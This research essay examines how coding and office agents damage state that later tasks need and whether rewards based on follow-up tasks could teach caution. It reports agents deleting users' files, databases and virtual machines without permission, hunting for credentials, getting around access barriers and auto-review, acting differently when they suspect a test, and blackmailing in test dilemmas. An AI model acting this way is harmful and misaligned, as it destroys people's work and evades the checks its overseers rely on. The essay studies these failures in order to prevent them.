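With the last row, an agent would not lose reward for a deletion that the developers also had to make. Each entry would need several runs because some disagreements occur by chance. The 55 later tasks in SWE-Maintain that don't depend on earlier ones are the obvious place to start. For those tasks, the original code should be about as good a starting point as the developers' code, so most of any remaining gap would come from destruction. Pan and colleagues do not report results for those 55 separately.

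### Bugs that share code

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence about missing work. Its benchmark contains 304 real bugs in 100 chains, nearly all three bugs long. The fixes in a chain overlap in the files, functions or classes they change. The agent attempts each bug under three conditions, and the results below are averages over seven models, each with three ways of managing its context.

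| Starting point | Bugs solved |
|---|---|
| Developers' fixes for the earlier bugs | 58.9% |
| Agent's own fixes, fresh session | 36.5% |
| Agent's own fixes, with the earlier conversation kept | 36.9% |

GPT-5.5 solved fewer of the later bugs in ChainSWE when it worked from its own earlier fixes, and the code it inherited seems to be the reason. Starting from the developers' fixes, it solved 61.2% of first bugs, 70.4% of second bugs and 75.9% of third bugs, so the later bugs were not harder. Starting from its own fixes, it solved 62.5%, 40.5% and 28.2%. Pan and colleagues write that ChainSWE cannot separate a later task's difficulty from the code the agent inherited, but this comparison seems to do so. Forgetting doesn't explain the decline either, because keeping the conversation made almost no difference on average, although GPT-5.5 gained 4.6 points from it.

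The gap is much larger than in SWE-Maintain, probably because the fixes overlap and because a bug counts as solved only if the existing tests for it also keep passing. The choice of chains may also widen the gap. Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, solved more than half of the bugs when starting from the developers' fixes, which favors bugs that are easy from that starting point.

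In the setup that kept the full history of each session, the models failed on a second or third bug 663 times. In 318 of those cases, the same model had solved the same bug when it started from the developers' fixes to the earlier bugs. When Jin and colleagues could trace such a failure to one shared file, the agent's earlier fix had left something out about nine times as often as it had changed too much. For instance, an agent working on MONAI, a medical imaging library, changed only two of the five files the developers had changed, and a later test failed even though the agent's next fix was correct. In the hardware design project amaranth, an agent rewrote three unrelated files while fixing a bug, and all eight tests for a later bug failed.

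The nine-to-one ratio suggests that most of the harm to later work comes from incomplete work. However, it compares the agent's fix with the developers' fix, not with the code before either fix. An agent can leave out a necessary change and break something else in the same fix. Incomplete work can also lead to destruction later. In about 40% of the 318 cases, the agent's attempt at the later bug broke a test that had been passing.

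Results from a chain of tasks are hard to interpret without comparison runs that start each task from the developers' code. *SWE-Chain* (2026) contains 12 series of software package upgrades, on which agents had an average resolution rate of 44.8%. That average alone doesn't show whether agents failed because the upgrades were difficult or because their earlier upgrades had damaged the code.

### Longer series

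In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on longer series of 9 to 23 tasks from each of seven projects. Each of the 98 tasks is a milestone, a group of related changes that together add a feature or make another substantial improvement. Agents scored over 80% when every milestone started from the official code, but the best score was 38.03% when they built on their own code. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

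The milestones are the same in both settings, so their difficulty can't explain the drop. But the settings differ in the agent's memory as well as in the code. In the continuous runs, an agent works through a long session, and its software shortens or summarizes older parts of the conversation. Jin and colleagues found that memory mattered little over three bugs, but it could matter more over 20 milestones.

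The score combines two measures. Recall is the share of the newly required tests that the agent gets to pass. Precision compares the tests it fixes with those it breaks:

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is low whenever either is low. As a series went on, total recall kept rising almost linearly while precision leveled off. The agents could still add features, but they couldn't keep the existing ones working.

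Precision is an imperfect measure of destruction because the count of broken tests may include features that the agent never built. If the list of tests that should keep passing comes from the official history, a feature missing after one milestone counts as broken at the next. To study the causes of failures for Claude Opus 4.6, Deng and colleagues followed each test that changed from passing to failing, then had another model compare the agent's changes with the official ones. That model attributed about 57% of the failures to faulty logic and the rest to omissions or unnecessary edits. Unnecessary edits are side effects by definition, but faulty logic can either spoil a new feature or break an old one.

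### Messy code

An agent could also leave code that passes every test but is hard to extend. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by having agents write a program from scratch and then repeatedly extend it. Its 36 problems contain 196 stages. In one problem, the agent writes a code search tool for Python, then has to add other programming languages and more complex searches. Each stage begins in a fresh session, and the agent never sees the tests.

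The study measured erosion, the share of a program's complexity that is in functions with more than ten separate paths through them. It calculated each function's complexity as the number of paths times the square root of the function's length in lines. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 human-written projects over their histories.

It is less clear that erosion harmed the later work. The share of stages in which agents passed the main tests fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, but the later stages may just require more. Orlanski and colleagues deliberately provide no reference code to start from, because they want agents to build on their own design decisions, so nobody can separate the effect of erosion from that of harder stages. Telling GPT-5.5 to avoid messy code cut its erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages where it passed every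 test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. In SWE-Maintain, none of the six properties that Pan and colleagues measured, including the complexity of the changed code, predicted when an agent's earlier change would hinder its next task.

The tests in SlopCodeBench give better evidence of harm. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests in 28.1% of stages, but also passed all the tests from earlier stages in only 14.8%. So in almost half of the stages where it passed the new tests, it failed at least one earlier test. These failures again include both features it had broken and features it had never got right.

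### Undoing a success within one task

Each of the 82 tasks in MettleBench, the test collection that comes with *AgentRewind*, has an ordered list of requirements that must all hold in the final state, so an action that satisfies one requirement can undo another. For example, moving a service to a new machine might involve transferring its data, updating its settings and keeping older client programs working.

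Each time the agent submits its work, the checks run in order and the agent learns only which requirement failed first. If requirement 5 fails on one submission and requirement 2 on the next, the agent has broken requirement 2 after meeting it. Counting such reversals would separate destroyed work from unfinished work without any extra runs. The main results instead give final success and average progress. Progress is the share of requirements satisfied before the first failure, so an agent that meets nine of ten requirements but breaks the second gets 10%.

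The creators screened every task to make sure an agent could complete it without returning to an earlier state. Even so, the seven models succeeded on only 28.0% to 73.2% of the tasks when they couldn't go back. Letting GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini return to an earlier state raised their success rates. This fits the idea that agents get stuck in states they created, but going back also restores the earlier conversation, so the improvement could come partly from abandoning a bad line of reasoning.

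### A robot in a hospital

Outside coding, *HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) gives models control of a simulated hospital robot. Each of ten chores has five steps with no reset between them. If the robot parks a trolley a few centimeters from its mark, it has to allow for the error every time it later tries to pick something up from the trolley.

In the first 15 runs, which covered three of the chores, the number of runs still going after each step was 15, 8, 4, 2 and 2. A run ends at its first failure, so it is unknown whether the robot could still have done the later steps. Jena and colleagues plan to run each step alone for comparison but have no results yet.

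One reported failure shows how easily a memory failure can be mistaken for damage. A card in the first picture names the forceps that the surgeon is keeping, and the robot must take the other pair in the second step. The software then removes that picture from the model's context, so the model has to write the information down. In two of the six runs that reached this step, the robot took the wrong forceps. The right pair was still available, so the robot had not destroyed anything it needed for the step.

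In office software, memory can make an even larger difference. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications whose state carries over from task to task. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 73.97 out of 100 when it could keep notes between tasks and 24.84 when it could not. If an experiment compared a long series with separate tasks and also changed the agent's memory, researchers could easily mistake an effect of that size for damage.

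### Damage that a passing test hides

Benchmarks that record only success or failure miss damage that only slows later work. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied this with the instruction files that many projects keep for coding agents, which list things like the command for running the tests. In one project, the maintainers had moved a folder of tests, but the instruction file still gave its old location.

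Mehtiyev and colleagues gave two Claude models 22 bugs to fix in three such projects. They tested each bug with the outdated line, with a corrected line, and with the line removed, for 732 runs in total. The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version they had. They acted on an outdated location in 133 runs and found the right one in 130 of those, usually within a few steps.

All three versions would score equally well on a pass-or-fail measure. But when the outdated line was the test command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used about 7.8 tool calls (actions such as running a command or opening a file) per run, compared with 5.8 when the line was correct. This analysis was exploratory, and the difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers detected no extra work in the other cases.

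The outdated command also meant that some of the agents' checks tested nothing. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with it, the agent's first check after the fix ran no tests because the folder no longer existed. The computer still reported success because the agent had passed the output through another program to shorten it. Only 21 of the 133 final reports mentioned the outdated location, and no agent corrected the file, so the next agent would face the same problem.

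Maintainers, not agents, caused this damage, so the study measures the effect of such damage, not how often agents cause it. An agent that moved a folder without updating the instruction file would cause the same problem. Removing the outdated line from the file did not help Sonnet, which again needed about 7.8 calls because it had to work out how to run the tests.

A future-task reward that discounts each step would penalize the delay. With γ at 0.99, a follow-up task that takes 5.8 calls earns about 0.943, and one that takes 7.8 earns about 0.925. If an agent has moved the folder as part of its task, updating the instruction file would take one more command and lower its reward by 0.02. When fixing a bug is the only follow-up task, the update raises the agent's total reward only if β is above about 1.06. At the β of 0.3 used for the disk, the agent would leave the file outdated. The update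 would raise total reward if the trainers added up the reward from at least four later sessions instead of averaging it. Adding it up is also closer to measuring the real harm, since agents read the file in every session.

### Using these measures as a reward

Trainers could take from these benchmarks real, runnable projects, series of tasks that people actually needed, and hidden tests for each task. The tests for earlier tasks could serve as scripted follow-up tasks, while later tasks need an agent to attempt them, as in the snapshot procedure. In ChainSWE, a chain cost between $4.30 and $6.80 with GPT-5.5 and between $0.20 and $0.40 with the small GPT-5.4-nano, so a training group of eight attempts would cost roughly $34 to $54 with GPT-5.5.

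The scoring rules would need changes. The strict standard in SWE-Maintain gives 0 as soon as any earlier test fails, so an agent that inherits a failure isn't penalized further for breaking other things. The reversibility reward has the same weakness, which here would affect the two-thirds of later tasks that start with a failing test. The progress score in MettleBench has a similar problem, because damage to anything after the first failed requirement doesn't change it.

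SWE-Milestone counts every broken test, which avoids that problem for agents that get at least one new test to pass. If a milestone requires 17 new tests to pass and the agent passes them all, breaking one old test lowers its score from 1 to 0.97, and breaking 100 lowers it to 0.26. But an agent that gets none of the new tests to pass scores 0 however many old tests it breaks.

Adding the two parts of the reward would fix this. The agent could earn its reward for the current task plus β times the share of old tests that still pass. But a milestone has 6,218 old tests on average, so with β at 0.3, breaking one would lower the reward by only 0.00005, far less than the 0.02 deducted for a single extra command. Grouping the tests by earlier task would give each task enough weight to matter. Trainers would also have to leave out tests that were already failing before the agent began, or this part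 of the reward would mostly repeat the reward for completing earlier tasks.

Training might not be the easiest remedy. Pan and colleagues recommend that agents run the tests for earlier tasks before they finish, so that they can repair a failure while its cause is still recent. Their agents could not do this because those tests were hidden. A fair trial of a future-task reward would compare an agent trained with that reward to one trained without it that can run the earlier tests.

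No such trial exists yet. These projects tested existing models and did not train any on the measures they propose, and Jena and colleagues say they do not claim that HospitalBench works as a training environment. The collections are also small. Training on all 100 episodes of SWE-Maintain would leave none for checking whether the agent had learned to preserve anything beyond what the tests cover. More would be fairly easy to produce, since Jin and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both built largely automatic ways to turn a project's history into a series of tasks. But those histories consist of code changes, so they would give an agent little practice at preserving a database backup or a deployment key.

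## Will the agent preserve only what the follow-up tasks check?

A future-task reward gives the agent no reason to keep a file that no follow-up task needs. In the disk example, Plan C (delete the cache and compress the logs) ranked first because one of the three later jobs was to trace a fault in the logs. Suppose the designer forgets that job. The two remaining jobs, restoring the database and publishing with the deployment key, then each count for half, and β is still 0.3.

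| Plan | Return for freeing the space | Added reward | Total | Can someone still trace the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete the backup | 0.98 | 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.15 | 1.13 | yes |
| B: delete the cache and the logs | 0.96 | 0.3 × 2/2 = 0.30 | 1.26 | no |
| C: delete the cache, compress the logs | 0.94 | 0.3 × 2/2 = 0.30 | 1.24 | yes |

Plan B now ranks first, so the agent learns to delete logs that nobody can regenerate, just to save one command. Raising β doesn't help, because Plans B and C each keep both jobs possible, so Plan C stays 0.02 behind.

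Early in training, the agent would seem to become more careful. If it starts by trying the three plans equally often, its average total is 1.21. Plans B and C both score above that, so both become more common. Once the agent stops trying Plan A and splits its attempts between B and C, the average is 1.25, and Plan C scores below it.

Trainers would not notice the loss from the training reward, since Plan B earns 1.26 and the careful plan earns 1.24. To detect it, they need a follow-up task that they keep out of training and use only to test what the agent preserves. They could use the forgotten job, which would fail after Plan B.

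### How many tasks have to need an item?

Let p be the share of follow-up tasks that need a particular item, and c the reward that the agent gives up by keeping it. Destroying the item lowers the future-task reward by βp, so the agent earns more by keeping it only if

βp > c, or p > c/β

If β is 0.3 and the agent runs one extra command, c is 0.02 and p must exceed about 1 in 15. If follow-up tasks succeed only 80% of the time on an intact disk, that threshold rises to about 1 in 12.

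| Extra commands needed to keep the item | β = 0.3 | β = 1 | β = 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 2% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 33% | 10% | 3.4% |

Raising β much beyond the value in the last column would make the agent refuse required deletions. Trainers could instead reduce the deduction for each command. Reducing it to 0.002 lowers the threshold for β = 0.3 from 1 in 15 to 1 in 150. With no deduction, Plans B and C would tie, so training would at least no longer discourage preserving the logs, but the agent would also lose the incentive to finish quickly.

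The threshold matters only for items whose removal would help with the current task, and removing the deployment key would not. The unchecked items most at risk are ones such as large files when the disk is full, or access rules when they block a command.

### Gaps in a fixed pool

Designers could try to avoid such gaps by collecting real jobs. Suppose 1% of the jobs people will want done on a machine need a certain item, and the designer randomly picks 100 jobs from the full set as a permanent pool of follow-up tasks. The chance that none of the 100 needs the item is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the machine holds 50 such items, the pool will miss about 18 of them on average. A pool of 500 jobs would have only a 0.7% chance of missing any given item.

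More training averages out the noise from drawing only a few follow-up tasks after each attempt, but it does not fix a gap like this, because an item that no task in the pool needs contributes nothing to the reward.

The agent may also destroy an item that tasks in the pool need, if too few of them need it. If one task in 100 needs the item, destroying it lowers the reward by 0.003 at a β of 0.3, which is much less than the penalty for running a command. At least seven of the 100 tasks would have to need it for the loss to outweigh that penalty. If the true share of tasks that need it is 1%, the chance of drawing seven or more is below 1 in 10,000.

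The reward can still protect rare items when one precaution saves many of them. Suppose a folder holds ten items, each needed by a different 1% of the follow-up tasks, and listing the folder before deleting it would save them all. That command keeps 10% of the tasks possible, which is worth 0.03 and outweighs the effort of running it. The agent therefore gains by learning to look before it deletes, even though no single item would justify the effort. Something similar may have happened in SafeLife, where one arbitrary goal reduced damage to cells that had no special connection with it.

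### A list or a habit

These sums describe the policy that earns the most reward, but a real model may learn something broader, because a neural network tends to respond to similar situations in similar ways. Suppose the follow-up tasks check database backups and deployment keys on a thousand different disks. An agent could learn the rule "keep backups and keys" or the rule "keep anything that nobody can regenerate." The two rules earn the same reward on every disk where the agent gains nothing by removing other files. But if the next disk holds the only copy of someone's photographs, the first rule lets the agent delete them.

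The model's earlier training may then determine which rule it learns. But when logs that the follow-up tasks don't check take up needed disk space, the broader rule requires an extra command, so training pushes the agent toward the narrower one.

No published experiment shows which rule a language model learns from a future-task reward. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of training, where developers rewarded or demonstrated one form of caution and the model later encountered situations the training had not covered.

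### OpenAI's simulated user

OpenAI noticed that its Codex coding agents were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made while the agents were working. OpenAI responded by changing the agent's reinforcement learning, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). A second model played the user and made edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and the agent earned reward if it did not revert them. OpenAI also added instructions to Codex's command-line program so that the model would settle conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

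This resembles a future-task reward with a single scripted follow-up task, which succeeds if the user's edits are still there. To measure the effect, OpenAI built a new test of whether a model preserves users' changes and avoids destructive actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives four models' scores on this test and on a related one, in which the agent has to undo its own changes after a long session and leave the user's alone.

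| Measure (higher is better) | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding destructive actions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Undoing changes: perfect reversion | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Undoing changes: user's work preserved | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex improved on the test that OpenAI had built for this training, but did worse than its predecessor on a related one. Both tests concern a user's edits in a shared workspace, but in the second the agent's task is to revert changes, so it has to work out which changes are its own. OpenAI has since trained its agents on that task too, with simulated user work to protect, and GPT-5.5 scored far higher.

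An agent that learned only what its trainers checked would produce scores like these, but they are weak evidence that this happened. The four models differ in many other ways, and the scores for undoing changes were already low before the simulated user was introduced. The improvement from 0.76 to 0.88 may also not come from training alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company had tested and deployed its earlier models with extra prompting against overwriting.

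OpenAI tried to train the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting even without the extra prompting, while also making them more autonomous. The newer version of the test deliberately puts users' changes and data in the agent's way, and also records whether the agent completed its task.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
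| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Sol failed in about one run in six, even on the kind of damage OpenAI had trained against. The second column also shows failures that the first leaves out, since GPT-5.5 did not complete the task correctly in half of the runs where it overwrote nothing.

OpenAI looked for a wider range of bad behavior by replaying its own employees' coding sessions with the new model, using another model to simulate the tools. A monitor graded the severity of each action. Severity 3 meant an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though both did so rarely.

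In one case from OpenAI's internal use, a user had allowed Sol to delete three virtual machines, identified by name. Sol could not find machines with those names, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them, and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later admitted that uncommitted work on one of them might be gone. A check for reverted edits could not have penalized this, because it didn't cover virtual machines or test whether the agent deleted only what it was allowed to.

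OpenAI attributes most such behavior to overeagerness and to treating actions as allowed unless clearly prohibited. It also suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings contributed.

### The deletions of July 2026

Within about a week of the GPT-5.6 system card, dated 9 July 2026, developers were reporting that Sol had deleted their data. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) collects several cases. Matt Shumer, the chief executive of OthersideAI, said that Sol had wiped nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task. Bruno Lemos lost a production database after the model ran "destructive integration tests" without being asked. Joey Kudish reported that Sol had deleted files it should not have touched. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a partly machine-written entry in its incident monitor,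 notes that OpenAI had warned of the risk.

On 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, published an explanation that Willison (2026) reproduces. OpenAI had investigated a handful of reports. Most involved full-access mode without a sandbox or auto-review, which uses a second model to check risky commands before they run. The agent had tried to set $HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This can happen, for example, when the change doesn't take effect and a cleanup command deletes whatever folder $HOME points to.

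Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that, to prevent further deletions, OpenAI was updating the model's standing instructions, steering more users toward safer permission settings and adding further safeguards. OpenAI also promised a full post-mortem. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that the company called the deletions extremely rare but said they should not happen even in unprotected mode.

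The reports are consistent with the model having learned a narrow kind of caution. OpenAI's published training and test were about protecting users' edits and data in the workspace where the agent was working, while these developers lost home folders and a live database. But the losses could have had several other causes.

The missing sandbox partly explains every case. Vaughan found no reported deletion in which Codex's sandbox or its approval step was active. By default, the sandbox stops the agent from editing anything outside the current project, so the same mistake would have done little harm with the sandbox on.

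According to Sottiaux, the model meant to delete a temporary folder but deleted the wrong one because of a path error. An agent that broadly respects other people's files could make the same mistake if it did not check the path first. Lemos's database is a better example of narrow caution, because an error with $HOME does not explain a decision to run destructive tests. However, that case is known from one developer's account.

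Sol may also have been less cautious in general. It scored below GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's test of overwriting, and it was more persistent. Nobody has compared Sol with an otherwise identical model that lacked the training against overwriting. The handful of reports also doesn't give a failure rate, because the number of sessions in full-access mode is unknown.

A future-task reward would penalize an accidental deletion as heavily as a deliberate one, because it depends only on the state the agent leaves behind. But it would do little to prevent rare accidents. Suppose that deleting the home folder makes the current task and every follow-up task fail. With β at 0.3, the agent loses 0.98 + 0.30 = 1.28. Printing the path first takes one command, which lowers the reward by 0.02, so this precaution raises the average reward only if the agent would otherwise make the mistake in more than 1 run in 64.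 If the mistake happens once in 10,000 runs, training favors the agent that doesn't check. A sandbox, or a filesystem that holds changes back until the user accepts them, protects much better against errors that rare.

### Broader training for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next flagship model did much better. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training in which the model works through many varied examples of how OpenAI's written principles apply to real situations. OpenAI also penalized cheating and unauthorized actions when they arose in other training tasks.

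In one test, OpenAI placed the models in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, sales and project-management software. The instructions were ambiguous, some items were easy to confuse with others, and the permissions were complicated, but every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when the model must stop and ask the user.

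| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive action, no policy | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action, with policy | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Any misaligned outcome, no policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any misaligned outcome, with policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Astra took no destructive actions in this test, even without the policy. But Sol took none either once it had the policy, so a written rule worked as well as the new training for this kind of harm. The new training made a larger difference to other harms, such as unauthorized purchases and data leaks.

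Two other tests are better evidence of how far the caution extends, because OpenAI built them after it had finished training Astra. In one, the model runs into a barrier such as an access-denied error. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In the other, auto-review has just rejected one of the model's commands. Sol retried a similar command or tried to get past the reviewer in 5% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra's training may still have included similar situations.

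The improvement was uneven. In a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs at severity 3 or above, compared with 73 of Sol's. But flags for searching for credentials became more common, and such a search came just before the PocketOS deletion. In one flagged run, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages.

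Explicit prohibitions also still mattered a great deal. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more clearly, Astra did so in 2 of 500.

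All of these results are harder to interpret because Astra often suspects it is being tested. In the replayed coding tasks, its reasoning mentioned this 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra still received about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol when every task where either model mentioned it was left out. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such suspicions in 41% to 51% of the samples from its tests, depending on the reasoning setting. It concluded that low rates of misbehavior in those tests were not substantial evidence either way.

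Astra makes it more plausible that developers can teach broad caution. But OpenAI changed many things at once, from the pre-training data to the grading of reinforcement learning, so Astra doesn't show which change was responsible.

### When training weakens existing caution

*Small agents should know what their tools do* reports a less encouraging result from a controlled experiment on much smaller models. The researchers built EffectWorld, a simulated office in which every tool is labeled by its effect. A *pure* tool only calculates, a *read* tool looks something up, and a *write* tool makes a change that someone can correct later. A *destructive* tool does something irreversible, such as deleting data, sending an email or paying for an order. An automatic checker replays each run and fails it if the agent used a destructive tool before the user had confirmed the action, or if anything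 outside the goal changed.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to imitate about 6,000 correct runs with 18 office tools, mixed with about 15,000 public examples of tool use. They tested it on office tasks and on an online shop with 17 tools that the training had not included. The ranges in the table come from two versions of the public examples.

| Test | Before training | After training |
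|---|---|---|
| Success on familiar kinds of office task | 53% | 99% |
| Success on office tasks with new kinds mixed in | 52% | 81–82% |
| Success on shopping tasks | 74% | 79–83% |
| Unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 shopping tasks | 7 | 24–37 |

In the familiar office tasks, the model made 94 destructive calls without confirmation before training and none after. In the shop, the trained model completed more tasks than before but was three to five times as likely to pay, cancel or refund without asking. When users asked it to buy something, it often paid immediately, and if they then objected to the wording of its answer, it paid again.

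Training can also weaken caution the agent already had, which is worse than failing to generalize. Before training, Qwen3-4B usually asked before spending money in the shop, and training on office tools weakened that habit. A future-task reward might do the same to an agent that starts with some general caution. If every follow-up task concerns backups and keys, the agent could become less careful with photographs than it was before training.

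Part of the reason may be that the model never saw the labels, which the researchers used to build and check the training runs. It saw only each tool's name, description and inputs, so it could easily have learned to ask for confirmation based on particular tool names. In another version, the researchers wrote the labels into the descriptions and renamed the office tools in a third of the simulated runs. Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19, a difference small enough to be chance. The share of purchase tasks completed with confirmation rose from 32% to 50%, but the untrained model had still been more careful.

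Teaching one kind of restraint could weaken another. In a further version, the researchers added 1,500 examples of declining a request because none of the available tools could do the job. The model recovered its original ability to decline such requests, which ordinary training had weakened, but its unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop rose to 64. It had apparently learned to choose more sharply between declining and acting, without asking for confirmation before it acted.

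The researchers also tried training on bad actions directly. One method showed the model a good and a bad action for the same situation and taught it to prefer the good one. This reduced unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop to 5, but success there was 16.6 points lower than for a model given only more of the ordinary training.

Unconfirmed destructive calls also rose after training in three other small models, from 1 to 45, 2 to 6 and 2 to 39. These comparisons are weaker evidence, because the untrained versions solved at most 14% of the shopping tasks and probably reached the payment step less often.

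The training examples covered only nine kinds of office task, and the models learned by imitation rather than from a reward. Larger models may generalize better. Still, the experiment shows that a model can score almost perfectly on the trained tools yet become less cautious with others, so researchers need to test an agent on things the training did not cover, both before and after training.

### Teaching the reasons

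The best case for expecting broader caution comes from work on a different kind of misbehavior. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

They first generated tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Its rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When they instead used responses that discussed the ethical reasons for acting well, the rate fell to about 3%, although the assistant avoided the bad option in both sets. Nearly three times as much data of this kind reduced it to about 1%.

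However, training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received the training.

In another set of training conversations, a user faces an ethical problem and asks for advice, so the assistant has no decision of its own to make and no tools to use. The assistant's answers follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave and why. Training on three million tokens (short pieces of text) of this advice improved the test score as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model did better in the broader audit. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. When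 Kutasov and colleagues left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate of misbehavior was 19%.

Documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well also helped. Together they reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories were not about blackmail. Varying the training environments helped less. The model improved faster on the dilemmas when ordinary safety conversations included more complicated instructions and tools it never needed.

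A trainer could apply the same idea to destruction. The model might advise a colleague who is about to clear a full disk, explaining which files the computer can regenerate, who might later need the others, and how to check for another copy. Those reasons apply to photographs as much as to logs, so the model might use them in cases that no follow-up task had checked. If the model learned them before training with a future-task reward, that training would start with a model already inclined toward the broader rule.

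Kutasov and colleagues did not test any of this on deleted files, and their results may not apply there. The dilemmas in their test make the ethical problem obvious, whereas an agent that deletes a folder may not know what is in it. Understanding why people need their files would not have helped Sol if it believed it was deleting a temporary folder.

The other difference is which behavior the training rewards. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded the model for behaving well. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a flawed reward in environments that encourage it. A reward based on follow-up tasks that don't check the logs is flawed in this way, because the model would earn 0.02 more each time it deleted them, however well it understood why they matter.

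## Which follow-up tasks should be used, and whose?

An agent loses no reward by destroying things that no follow-up task needs, so the choice of tasks determines what the reward protects. Krakovna and colleagues avoided writing a list of tasks by making every possible state an equally likely goal. This works in a gridworld but poorly on a real machine. Designers could instead take tasks from records of past work, have a language model write them for each machine, or learn from people which tasks matter most.

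### Where the tasks could come from

Treating all states as equally likely goals can understate the harm of deleting files. Each goal in the formula is a complete description of a state, including the contents of every file, and the best policy for reaching that goal can use the description. If the agent deletes the deployment key, the best policy for getting it back is to type it out again. This takes one command, so with γ at 0.99 the goal loses about 1% of its value. Nobody at the company could do the same, because nobody knows the key by heart. Vases don't have this problem, since knowing what a vase looked like doesn't mend it. Follow-up tasks on a computer therefore need to have a purpose, such as publishing a new version, and whoever attempts them must start without the lost contents.

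Most possible states of a disk are also ones that nobody would ever want. Krakovna told AXRP that a measure of side effects probably can't be useful without some information about what people value. In an example from Stuart Armstrong, a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which matters only if there was something special about the water. Krakovna suggested describing states as coarsely as possible while keeping every difference that people care about. On a disk, one such difference might be whether the database can still be restored. But somebody then has to decide which differences count, and that means writing part of the list that the uniform distribution was meant to avoid.

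Records of real work, such as support tickets and command histories, contain only jobs that somebody wanted, but rare jobs seldom appear in them. If a company does 20 jobs a week on a machine and restores the database once in two years, the restore is 1 job in 2,080. With β at 0.3, deleting the backup lowers the reward by 0.00014, less than a hundredth of the penalty for one command. Records also leave out disasters that haven't happened yet and the needs of people who never file a ticket.

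A language model could inspect the starting snapshot and write jobs for whatever it finds there. If the disk holds family photographs, it could write a job that needs them, which a fixed list of office jobs would miss. But it could easily overlook an uninformatively named file that a program on another machine reads once a month. If the same model also does the current task, it will probably overlook the same things, so a different model or a person should write some of the jobs.

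The fourth source is human feedback, which Krakovna and colleagues mention only as future work. People could compare two follow-up tasks and choose the one that would be worse to lose, and a model could learn weights from their answers. Krakovna and colleagues doubt that an agent could reliably learn to avoid side effects from human oversight alone, because this depends on how varied the supervised situations are. They suggest starting with the automatic reward and adding human feedback, so that people have to give less of it. Feedback leaves out whatever the people giving it don't know about, and the interests of anyone the trainers didn't ask.

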